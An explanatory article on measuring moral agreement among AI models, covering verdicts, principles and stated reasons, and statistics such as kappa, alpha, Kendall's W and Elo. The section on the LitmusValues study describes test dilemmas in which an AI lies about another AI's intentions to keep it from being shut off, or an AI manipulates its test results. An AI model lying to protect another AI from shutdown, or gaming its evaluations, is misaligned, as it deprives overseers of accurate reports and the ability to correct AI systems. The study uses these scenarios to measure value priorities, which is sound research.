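# Measuring moral agreement among AI models: verdicts, principles and reasons

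## What does it mean for two AI models to agree about morality?

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions in text. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them. People ask them factual questions and also moral ones, such as whether to report a colleague, whether a white lie was acceptable, or who was at fault in a family quarrel. Researchers ask different companies' models the same moral questions and compare the answers, partly to find out whether the models are coming to hold the same moral views.

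Whether two AI models agree about morality depends on what the researcher compares. Two models may give the same answer and defend it differently, or endorse the same general rule and apply it differently. Words such as "judge" and "view" need some care because they come from human life. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, uses moral vocabulary for what models output and makes no claim that a model has moral standing or can bear guilt. Using the words in this limited sense is enough to compare models.

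### Verdict, principle and stated reason

Suppose Ruth promises to help her friend Paul move house on Saturday but goes to the beach instead, and Paul carries everything down three flights of stairs alone. A researcher describes this to two models and asks whether Ruth did wrong. Both say she did. When the researcher asks why, Model A says that Ruth hurt Paul, while Model B says that she had promised to help and people are obliged to keep their promises.

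A *verdict* is a model's judgment on one case, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "the narrator is at fault". A *stated reason* is the consideration a model cites for a verdict, whether or not that consideration produced it. In Ruth's case, the two models give the same verdict but different stated reasons. A *principle* is a general moral claim or priority that covers many cases, such as "promises bind" or "honesty outranks loyalty". The two answers do not show which principles the models would endorse, although model B's comes close because it cites a general rule. A researcher would have to ask the models about the rule directly (is it wrong to break a promise when nobody suffers?) or infer their principles from verdicts on many cases.

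Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, similarly distinguish the label that a person or model gives a case from the rationale behind it. In one part of their study, any person or model that labelled an everyday action morally wrong also picked one or more considerations from a list of ten. The list includes harm and promissory fidelity (keeping one's promises), so models A and B would match on the label and differ on the rationale. Machidon and colleagues call the ten entries principles, but each pick explains a single judgment, so it is a stated reason in the sense given above. They also do not treat the picks as evidence of what caused a model's output.

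Small changes to Ruth's Saturday produce other combinations. Suppose she missed the move because a neighbour wanted a lift to a clinic. Both models might endorse the principle that promises bind unless something more urgent comes up, but reach different verdicts because only one considers the lift urgent. Or suppose she phoned Paul that morning to cancel. The models might cite the call for opposite verdicts, one because it excuses her and the other because it makes her conduct worse, since she had hours to find a replacement and did not try. Two models can also share both a verdict and a stated reason but hold different principles. Both might cite Paul's miserable day, while one holds that only harm makes an act wrong and the other endorses a list of duties on which harm is one item.

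Two models that agree at one level may therefore disagree at another, and this can matter in practice. If Paul had forgotten the arrangement and hired movers, model A's reason would no longer apply to Ruth, but model B's still would. Researchers have studied verdicts more than reasons. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 68 test verdicts, and 33 (48%) also ask the model for a justification.

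### A commission that agreed on cases

The best-known human precedent comes from medical ethics. In 1974 the US Congress set up a National Commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Its eleven members included Albert Jonsen, an ethicist and at that time a Catholic priest, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff. The experience led the two men to write *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

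Toulmin had already told the story in a 1981 article, which Benjamin quotes in *The Value of Consensus* (1995). The commissioners usually agreed on their recommendations, even quite detailed ones. When they tried to justify them by principle, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. They knew what they were agreeing about, but they "could not agree why they agreed". Toulmin repeated the account in a 2004 interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services, recalling that perhaps two of the eleven would dissent at the end of each round of discussion.

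Casuistry is reasoning from case to case by comparison with clear examples. *The Abuse of Casuistry* locates moral understanding mainly in recognizing such examples, which are typical instances of fairness, cruelty, lying and so on. On this view, agreement about cases is solid, and people can do without a shared theory. Toulmin went further in a passage that Benjamin reproduces in a note. He suspected that the appeal to principles served to reconcile the commission's joint conclusions with each commissioner's other commitments, and did not give its judgments a firmer foundation. If he was right, the reasons that the commissioners gave were a poor guide to how they had reached their verdicts. The reasons that models give may be a poor guide in the same way.

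The commissioners did not always agree, though. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted most of the Belmont Report (the commission's short statement of principles), said in a 2006 talk, *Children and Clinical Research*, that they stalled for about a year over how much risk researchers may impose on children who will get no direct benefit from a study. The majority finally accepted a minor increase over minimal risk, provided the procedures resembled ones the children already knew and the research promised important knowledge about their disorder. Two commissioners dissented, objecting to the majority's reasons as well as its conclusion. One of them, the lawyer Robert Turtle, called the majority's rationale "strictly utilitarian", meaning that it rested on benefit to others alone. Beauchamp thought the dissenters were largely right about how heavily the majority had relied on public benefit,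 though he denied that this was its only commitment. So a difference over reasons sometimes showed up as a difference over verdicts, and Toulmin's anecdote fits the commission's easier questions better than its hardest one.

The commission also shows that people can agree on principles and still have most of the disputed cases left to settle. By the time Beauchamp began drafting, the eleven commissioners had chosen three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and weighing risks against benefits) and justice. Beauchamp told HHS that when he asked the staff director what the three meant, the director was not sure, and was not sure that the commission knew either. The commissioners also did not rank the principles. In HHS's *Albert Jonsen*, an interview from the same oral history, Jonsen explains that one resolves conflicts between them by looking at the circumstances of the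 case. Toulmin was more critical in his own interview for HHS. He thought that his colleagues had been too easily satisfied with the wording of the principles and had given too little thought to balancing them.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that people in legal controversies try to agree on the outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to agree on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this contributes to social stability and lets people with different outlooks show each other respect.

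Toulmin's commissioners disagreed once they gave their reasons, but Sunstein's participants can share a reason if it stays modest, such as "Paul was counting on her." Models A and B could both cite that reason, one because disappointed people suffer and the other because a promise gives someone a claim. A researcher who asks for one short sentence of explanation may therefore find agreement where another who asks for a paragraph finds a dispute.

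Benjamin distinguishes two kinds of consensus from compromise. In a *complete consensus*, people share the conclusion and the argument for it. In an *overlapping consensus*, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, they reach the same conclusion from different premises. In a compromise, they back a joint position while keeping personal views that conflict with it. Benjamin's example is the British inquiry led by Mary Warnock. Most of its members recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, a middle course between people who gave the embryo the full status of an adult and people who gave it much less. Model outputs can resemble a compromise too. If two models both answer "it depends", many scoring schemes will record a match, although the models might give different answers if the researcher removed that option.

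### How a model produces an answer

Comparing models differs from comparing commissioners in several ways that affect the numbers. A company first trains a model to predict how a passage continues, using a very large body of text that includes many kinds of moral talk. The company then tunes the model to give the kind of answer it wants. In the most common approach, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In another, which Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI, the company writes principles and trains the model to answer in line with them. Machidon and colleagues describe the second approach as closer to explicit moral instruction, but note that developers still mostly check the result by looking at preferred behaviour. When two models both condemn Ruth, the cause may be the text, the tuning or both, and we cannot tell which from the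 answer alone.

Answers also vary between runs. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose two models each answer "wrong" about Ruth in 80% of runs and "not wrong" in the other 20%. If a researcher asks each model once, the probability that their answers match is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The models would therefore disagree in almost a third of such comparisons, even though their tendencies are identical. A single model asked twice would contradict itself just as often. Researchers should therefore repeat their questions and report how stable each model is before reporting how far the models differ. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 28 of the 69 papers (41%) tested consistency, either across similar scenarios or across repeated questions.

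The *prompt*, which is the text the researcher gives the model, can also shift the verdict through the wording of the case, the order of the answer options or a request to explain before answering. Snoswell and colleagues found that 45 of the papers (65%) addressed effects of wording and presentation in some form. Instructions can also help keep models from adding different facts to the same case. Machidon and colleagues told their human annotators and their models to take each scenario as stated, to assume ordinary circumstances and to add no hypothetical facts. Without such rules, one model might suppose that Ruth was ill, or that Paul had other helpers, and the two models would then be judging different cases.

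### Agreement at one time, and convergence

Agreement at one time is the degree to which given models' answers match on a given set of cases under a given prompt. *Convergence* is agreement that grows, either over time or with reflection. To show convergence over time, a researcher needs comparable measurements from at least two dates. Suppose this year's models from two companies match on 85 of 100 contested cases (cases on which informed judges divide). From that figure alone, the researcher cannot tell whether agreement has risen, fallen or stayed the same. If the previous year's models matched on 70 of the same cases under the same prompt, agreement has risen, but the researcher still cannot tell from the two figures whether one model moved towards the other or both moved towards a third position.

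Measuring convergence with reflection requires a different design, in which researchers record verdicts before and after the models consider arguments. Benjamin makes an equivalent distinction for ethics committees. He argues that complete consensus is rare when a committee begins its discussion, because committees mostly receive contested questions and have mixed memberships, and that it develops more often towards the end, after open discussion. He also warns that pressure to agree can lead members to avoid controversial issues and ignore unpopular views, so greater agreement after discussion may come from this pressure as well as from reflection.

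Most studies of models measure agreement at only one time. Researchers could in principle measure how agreement changes by running the same cases again on newer models, since 66 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed use fixed sets of cases. But Snoswell and colleagues point out that newer models may have been trained on those published cases. A rise in agreement on an old test could then reflect familiarity with the test.

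Measuring moral agreement has practical value because models already moderate content, draft advice and support teaching. If their verdicts differ by company, the moral advice people receive depends on which product they use, while a single mistake can reach everybody if the verdicts are all the same. A more ambitious reason for measuring agreement concerns moral change. Suppose newer models treat same-day cancellations like Ruth's more leniently than older models did. This could be an improvement or mere drift. People sometimes offer agreement among models as evidence of improvement, arguing that if several companies' models have moved the same way, better reasons are probably the cause.

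That argument relies on convergence, so a snapshot cannot support it. It also assumes that agreement carries some weight as evidence. Philosophers have long held that agreement alone does not make a position right. Benjamin accepts this, but he gives moral weight to a consensus when the group has access to the relevant expertise, considers every reasonable position fairly, lets no member or faction dominate, and reaches its agreement without coercion. The burden then falls on those who disagree. It is an open question whether a set of models that learned from much of the same text can meet conditions written for a committee of separate people.

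## How is agreement on verdicts measured, and how much is there?

Nearly all of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed test verdicts. Of the 69, 52 (75%) score verdicts against a reference answer, which may come from crowd workers or experts. Only 10 (15%) check whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people would accept.

Researchers have to compare two models directly to find out how far they agree, because each model's score against a reference is a poor guide to their agreement. Suppose two models each match the reference on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. They agree with each other on all 100 if they miss the same ten cases, but on only 80 if they miss entirely different ones.

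Direct comparison also avoids a difficulty that Snoswell and colleagues raise about reference answers. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that different ways of combining people's judgments produce different "correct" answers, with no good way to choose among them. Comparing two models requires no correct answer, so a high agreement score does not show that the shared verdicts are good.

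### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percent agreement* is the percentage of cases on which two models give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high merely because both models give one verdict in most cases. If one model answers "wrong" in every case and another does so in 90% of cases, they will agree on 90% of cases, even though the first model's verdicts don't depend on what happened in any of them.

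*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much agreement the two models' answer frequencies would produce by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of cases on which model A gives a verdict times the share on which model B gives it, summed over all possible verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

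The table shows two sets of 100 cases. The models agree on 90 cases in each set, but in one set they nearly always answer "wrong", and in the other they give each verdict equally often.

| | Mostly "wrong" | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "wrong" | 85 | 45 |
| Both answer "not wrong" | 5 | 45 |
| Only model A answers "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Only model B answers "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
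| Expected agreement | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The scores differ, at 0.44 and 0.80, because the models agree less about which acts to excuse in the lopsided set. There, model B excuses only five of the ten acts that model A excuses, while in the even set it excuses 45 of model A's 50. Two models that each answer "wrong" 90 times out of 100 must match on at least 80 cases, so 90 matches is less impressive than it looks.

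The same thing happens with real data. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests AI judges that grade how other AI systems use software tools, which is not a moral task but raises the same statistical problem. Pairs of judges agreed 92.6% of the time on average (kappa 0.559) when they had no reference answer to consult, and 79.1% of the time (kappa 0.419) when they had one. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the higher figure to a prompt that squeezed the verdicts into a narrow range, rather than to genuine consensus. It also gives the usual labels for kappa: 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 or more "substantial". The cutoffs between these labels are only conventions.

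Kappa depends on how often each verdict occurs, so the same two models can have a low kappa on a set of obvious wrongs and a high one on a mixed set. This makes it unsafe to compare kappas from different sets of cases. If both models judge every case to be wrong, for example, expected agreement is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It is therefore best to report percent agreement, kappa and the count of each verdict together.

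### Comparing more than two models

With several models, a researcher can compute kappa for each pair or use *Fleiss' kappa*, which gives a single figure for the group. For each case, it finds the share of pairs that agree. Five models, for example, form ten pairs. If four models answer "wrong" and one does not, six pairs agree; if they split three to two, four pairs agree. Fleiss' kappa averages these shares over all the cases and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from all the models' pooled answers.

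*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For yes-or-no verdicts with no missing answers, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly identical. Alpha also works when some answers are missing, for example because a model refused or returned something unreadable. It also lets the researcher give more weight to larger disagreements, so that "very wrong" against "slightly wrong" counts for less than "very wrong" against "fine".

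### Five models and 100 scenarios

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used alpha to measure agreement among Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios in two modes. In "instant" mode, it answered with reasoning switched off or, in Gemini's case, at its lowest setting. In "thinking" mode, it generated intermediate reasoning before answering. Madur asked each question three times per mode and took the majority verdict.

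The 100 scenarios included 15 versions of the trolley problem (whether one may sacrifice one person to save several), 25 cases on themes such as fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and 10 current policy dilemmas. The other 50 were variants of 20 base cases that changed the wording or a detail such as a person's age or nationality. The set therefore contains 70 distinct situations, so the results are somewhat less certain than a count of 100 suggests.

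Alpha was 0.78 in instant mode, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.70 to 0.86, and 0.79 in thinking mode. Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed especially closely, with a kappa of about 0.84 in both modes. From these figures alone, the five models appear to largely share their moral verdicts, and reasoning appears to make no difference.

Madur then split the scenarios by whether all five models gave the same verdict in instant mode. All five agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, alpha was only 0.08, close to what chance would produce, and an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. Across all 100 scenarios, percent agreement was about 90%.

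The alpha of 0.08 is low partly because Madur chose the 21 scenarios for the disagreement they produced among the models, as Madur acknowledges. When five models split on a yes-or-no case, at most six of the ten pairs of models can agree. Even if only one model had dissented in each of the 21 cases, alpha could not have exceeded about 0.21.

The splits were also milder than "close to chance" suggests. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that 15 of the 21 cases split four to one and six split three to two, so most of the disputed scenarios still had a clear majority. Madur lists the votes for 13 of them, and in those each of the five models was the lone dissenter at least once. Gemini, for instance, was the only model to judge it permissible to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five workers. In the four listed cases that split three to two, Claude and GPT-5.5 were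 always on the same side. In two of those, on desecrating a flag and selling body parts, the three American models answered "permissible" and the two Chinese models did not. Two cases are too few to establish a national pattern, but differences of this kind can be missed if one looks only at the overall alpha of 0.78.

The models appeared to disagree less with reasoning switched on. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur treats this result as only suggestive. The confidence interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero, and the test on the individual scenarios (p = 0.026) would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

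Another reason for caution is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of items chosen for an extreme result to look less extreme when measured again. Some of the 21 disputed scenarios may have split the models by chance in the instant-mode run, and those would probably have looked less divisive in any second run, with or without reasoning. Agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, and it did on four of them, with a different model as the lone dissenter each time. Thinking mode produced roughly 27 more agreeing pairs among the disputed scenarios and 16 fewer among the unanimous ones, which is why the overall alpha hardly moved.

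It is hard to say how much of the narrowing is due to regression. The models were fairly *self-consistent*, meaning that they usually repeated their own verdicts. In any one mode, a model's three answers to the same question differed on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, which limits how much of the narrowing could be due to chance. But Madur ran three of the five models at a setting that suppresses random variation, so the repeats may understate how unsettled those models' verdicts were. A second instant-mode run with slightly different wording would help, because reasoning could not explain any rise in agreement on the 21 scenarios in that run. The amount of reasoning also differed between models, from an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

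### How the choice of cases sets the result

Madur's data can also be used to show how much an average depends on the cases that go into it. Overall percent agreement is simply a weighted average:

overall agreement = (share of easy cases × agreement on them) + (share of contested cases × agreement on them)

With 79 easy scenarios at 100% agreement and 21 disputed ones at 54%, overall agreement is 90%. If the same models had answered each kind of question just as they did, overall agreement would have been 77% with half of the scenarios disputed, and 64% with 21 easy scenarios and 79 disputed ones.

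Published figures vary over a similar range. Machidon and colleagues selected short, clear items and found that three leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time, while *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found agreement of 63% to 77% between pairs of models on personal conflicts that people had posted to Reddit. The studies used different models, instructions and cases, and the difference in cases could produce a gap of this size by itself, so these two results don't show that models have diverged or that one group of models is more like-minded than the other.

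Madur points out a second problem with easy cases, which is that models may agree on them because they have memorised a standard answer. Many of Madur's trolley scenarios are classics that textbooks and websites have discussed for decades, and all five models almost certainly encountered them in training. If the models are repeating memorised answers, adding more of these cases to a test would raise the agreement score without helping us predict how the models would judge a new situation.

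Researchers can reduce the problem by deciding which cases are contested without looking at the models' verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), for example, groups its dilemmas by the level of consensus among people. Researchers could then report agreement between models separately for each group. Because the models could still agree unanimously on a case that divides people, low agreement on the contested cases would be a real finding. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide, since a case may divide people for reasons that do not affect models, but it avoids the circularity.

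Averages can also mislead when researchers combine a model's answers before comparing it with other models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) averaged each model's choices over 12 sets of cases. Four of the five models then ranked moral violations in almost the same order, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the model's ranking on any single set.

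Models can also disagree because they are unsure what the question means. In *UDHRBench* (2026), AI models judged whether other models' answers violated human rights. Some pairs of judges reached a kappa of only 0.26 to 0.34, which *UDHRBench* attributes to different standards of evaluation. ChatGPT and Gemini reached 0.69. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised their kappa to 0.77 and increased agreement for every other pair. Some of the original disagreement was therefore probably about what counts as a "violation", and the examples were enough to resolve it. Whether models that need examples to agree should count as sharing a moral view depends on the purpose. A company that wants interchangeable content moderators should look at agreement with examples, but the figure without examples is more relevant to whether models have come to similar views by themselves.

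### Yes-or-no answers, graded answers and abstentions

Besides its cases, a test has an *elicitation protocol*, which is how the researcher obtains the answer, including the instructions, the answer options and whether the model may abstain. Snoswell and colleagues found verdict formats ranging from a choice between "right" and "wrong" to rating scales, longer lists of options and free text. "Agreement" means something slightly different in each format.

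A yes-or-no format doesn't record how close a verdict was. Suppose three models rate an act's acceptability from 0 to 100 and give it 49, 51 and 99. If the researcher counts everything above 50 as "acceptable", the models at 51 and 99 agree and the models at 49 and 51 disagree, even though 51 is much closer to 49 than to 99. This can affect measured agreement a good deal on contested cases, where many ratings may lie near the middle.

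Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, compared yes-or-no questions with numerical ratings, using ten leading models and 20 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a choice between causing harm or breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. The models rated both options in many equivalent wordings, and Huang subtracted one rating from the other to get a score between −1 and 1. The models placed the dilemmas in broadly the same order, although Gemini 3 Flash consistently departed from it. The form of a yes-or-no question influenced the answer most when a model's score was near zero, meaning that it rated the two options about equally. Yes-or-no verdicts therefore tend to be least dependable on close dilemmas, where researchers most want to know whether models agree.

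Numerical answers need a different measure, because few people would say that two models disagree if one answers 24 and the other 25. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from six companies, and about half of a sample of 500 people, what quantity would be legally reasonable in 25 situations. Reasonableness is a legal standard, but many of the questions have a moral side, such as how many inappropriate comments a co-worker may make before someone should report them. Patel and colleagues measured spread as the median distance of the answers from the median answer.

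The models' answers clustered more tightly than people's on most questions. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. For the length of a traffic stop, the typical distance from the middle answer was three minutes for people and zero for models. But the models' answers were more spread out on a few questions, including how long the government may detain an immigrant to deport them. The typical distance on that question was 60 days for models and 8 for people.

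Their middle answer to the detention question was also far higher, at 90 days against 10. Even when the models' answers were close together, they could differ from people's. The models clustered around 5% when asked what share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on additional safety features, while the middle human answer was 15%. These spreads are only a rough guide to agreement between models, because Patel and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times and pooled the answers. A wide spread may mean that the models differ from one another, that individual models answer inconsistently, or both.

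Some researchers avoid graded scales. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) offered only "agree" and "disagree", partly because models often use the middle points of a scale inconsistently and may settle on them without engaging with the question. A pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) provides some evidence for the second concern. Models could favour themselves, favour another person or choose a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced option every time. Percent agreement was therefore perfect, kappa would have been undefined, and the pilot did not show which way the models leaned. The main experiment left out the balanced option.

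Removing the middle option also creates a problem, because a model with no preference can appear to have one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When the models were asked about their preferences in general terms, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. *Mind the Gap* excluded these answers because they cannot contribute to a ranking.

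How a study treats neutral answers can considerably change the agreement it reports. Suppose two models judge 100 cases. Both answer "it depends" on 60, only one commits to a verdict on 10, and both commit on the remaining 30, where their verdicts match 18 times. If "it depends" counts as a verdict, the models agree on 78% of the cases (60 + 18 out of 100). If the study counts only the cases where both commit, they agree on 60% (18 out of 30). Forcing both models to choose on all 100 cases would give a third figure, which can't be calculated from these data.

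The number of categories has a similar effect. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two options, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem, to dilemmas that had two. Models and people matched only modestly on which of the four options they picked, but when people chose one of the new options, models were much more likely to choose one too. This comparison is between models and people, but broader categories would also produce more matches between two models.

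Models do not always hedge when they have the chance. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip, while people did so more often. Huang let models answer in free text, and 97.5% of the answers committed to one course of action. Both studies asked for a decision in a specific situation, whereas *Mind the Gap* found its rates of 48% to 100% neutral answers when it asked about general preferences. That may explain part of the difference, though some of its models also gave mostly neutral answers in concrete scenarios. Abstention seems to depend on the combination of model and question, so researchers should report it for each model rather than assume a common rate.

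A refusal is harder to interpret than "it depends", because a model may refuse a request that didn't ask for a verdict. *TenetBench* (2026) tested models on requests that would breach professional codes of ethics. The models largely agreed about which requests were improper but differed in how many of those they declined. Two of the models declined less often with reasoning switched on and instead complied, often with a warning. A researcher who counted each refusal as "wrong" and each completed request as "permissible" would record disagreement between models that had recognised the same requests as improper.

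## How is agreement on principles measured?

Researchers can record a model's verdicts directly, but finding out which principles it holds takes more work. They can ask the model to endorse or rank principles, or they can give it concrete cases where principles conflict and infer from its choices how much weight it gives to each. The two methods can produce different rankings for the same model, so the choice of method matters when assessing a claim that models share principles.

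### Asking models to rank values

Suppose several models put the same list of values in order of importance. *Kendall's W* measures how closely their orders match. The researcher adds up the ranks that the models gave to each value. If the models agree, some values have very low totals and others very high ones; if they disagree, the totals bunch together. W compares the spread of the totals with the widest spread possible:

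W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of values, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each value's total and the average total. W is 1 if every model ranks the values in the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal. For example, when three models rank four values identically, the totals are 3, 6, 9 and 12, S is 45 and W is 1. If one model swaps its first two values, the totals become 4, 5, 9 and 12, S falls to 41 and W falls to 0.91.

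For two rankings, researchers more often use *Spearman's rank correlation*, written rho:

rho = 1 − 6 × D / (n × (n² − 1))

D is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks of each value. Rho is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, ran three studies, the last of which covered 75 models. In the first, they asked 11 models open-ended questions about what an AI system needs to function well, and sorted the answers into six themes: ethics and responsibility, social good, performance, adaptive capacity, relational integration (building trust with users) and agency (setting and pursuing goals independently). In the second, 11 models ranked the six themes 20 times each. Every model put agency last every time, so Lau and colleagues excluded it when they calculated agreement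 between models. For the other five themes, Kendall's W was 0.717, which corresponds to an average Spearman's rho of about 0.69 between pairs of models. Each model's own 20 rankings were also fairly consistent, with W ranging from 0.66 to 0.98.

The models mainly agreed on dividing the themes into two groups. They placed ethics, social good and performance above adaptive capacity and relational integration, but the differences within each group were not statistically significant. The shared ranking therefore doesn't show whether the models would put ethics above performance, which is what we would most want to know if the two conflicted.

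Lau and colleagues caution that they supplied both the themes and their definitions, so the models might not produce the same hierarchy if they had to name the priorities themselves. The choice of items also affects W. Keeping agency in the calculation would have raised it to about 0.84, because adding an item that everyone ranks last makes the orders look more alike, much as easy cases raise agreement on verdicts. The themes also describe a good AI system in general, and some, such as performance, are not moral principles.

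In the third study, 75 models and 376 people in the United States rated the themes from 0 to 10 instead of ranking them. Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human order but that some exaggerated the differences. On average, the models gave ethics 9.81 and agency 1.79, while people gave them 6.93 and 3.55. Much of the match in order comes from agency, which both groups rated far below the other five themes. The published averages give a rho between models and people of 0.49 for all six themes, but only 0.10 without agency. People's average ratings of the other five are within 0.73 points of each other, so the human order of those themes is not very firm.

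### Inferring priorities from choices

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the second approach in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, with a method called LitmusValues. They took the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, and condensed them into 16 values: equal treatment, freedom, protection, truthfulness, respect, care, justice, professionalism, cooperation, privacy, adaptability, wisdom, communication, learning, creativity and sustainability.

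To create dilemmas in which these values conflict, Chiu and colleagues started with 1,040 short questions about the behaviour of advanced AI, such as whether a model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep it from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, from which they sampled 3,000. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

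Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that supported each of the two possible actions. Human annotators rated how well the listed values supported the actions in 150 dilemmas, and the average rating was 4.25 out of 5. Each model under test then chose one action per dilemma. If a model chose to expose the manipulation, for instance, that counted as a win for truthfulness over the values that supported keeping quiet, such as protection.

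Chiu and colleagues turned these wins and losses into *Elo ratings*, a system devised for ranking chess players. Every value starts with the same rating, say 1000. Before each contest, a formula gives the expected score of value A against value B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A wins, its rating rises by K × (1 − expected score); if it loses, its rating falls by K × expected score. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K sets the step size, and a typical choice is 32, as in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026). Two values rated 1000 each have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. If the two are compared again, the first winner has an expected score of about 0.55, so it gains 14.5 points for winning and loses 17.5 for losing. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than a win by the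 higher-rated value does.

Each update builds on the previous one, so the same contests in a different order can produce slightly different ratings. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore adds the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the strengths at once from the full set of results. In this model, the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

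When Chiu and colleagues ranked the 16 values by rating, the companies' flagship models all placed privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed over care, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked in their top three, GPT-4.1 tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher instructed to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it to a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. Because Gemini and DeepSeek also ranked privacy first or second, we could not have predicted from their rankings alone that they would favor care here. A value's rank summarizes how it fares over many dilemmas, and it can still lose in any one of them.

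Chiu and colleagues use Spearman's correlation to compare rankings from the same model, for example its priorities when an action affects people and when it affects other AI systems. The same formula can compare rankings from two models, but it can make a disagreement like the one over care look small. Suppose two models rank 15 of the 16 values in the same order, but one puts care third and the other puts it eleventh. Rho is still 0.89, even though the second model ranks eight values above care that the first ranks below it.

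LitmusValues has some of the same limits as a survey. The researchers chose the list of values, and because they drew it from the companies' guidelines, it omits values such as loyalty and gratitude. The actions also combine several values. In a dilemma about whether to play down the risks of another AI system, protection supports both reporting the risks accurately and playing them down, so we can't tell from either choice how much weight a model gives to protection.

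### Small gaps, and rankings that may not exist

A ranking records which value comes first but not by how much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, provide data that show why this matters. They described pairs of people by one act each and asked ten models which person was morally better. Their 229 acts fall under the five headings of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral concerns. Each act received an Elo rating, and these are the averages for two of the models:

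| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1028 (1st) | 1006 (3rd) |
| Care | 1005 (2nd) | 989 (4th) |
| Loyalty | 1000 (3rd) | 1018 (1st) |
| Fairness | 995 (4th) | 1015 (2nd) |
| Sanctity | 967 (5th) | 972 (5th) |

Rho between these two rankings is only 0.20, although the ratings behind them are close together. By the Elo formula, an act with the average care rating would beat one with the average fairness rating 51% of the time for Claude and 46% of the time for Kimi. Each act took part in only about 15 comparisons per model, so some of these differences may be noise. A low rank correlation can therefore make models' priorities look more different than they are, and a high one can hide disagreement, so researchers should publish the ratings along with the ranks.

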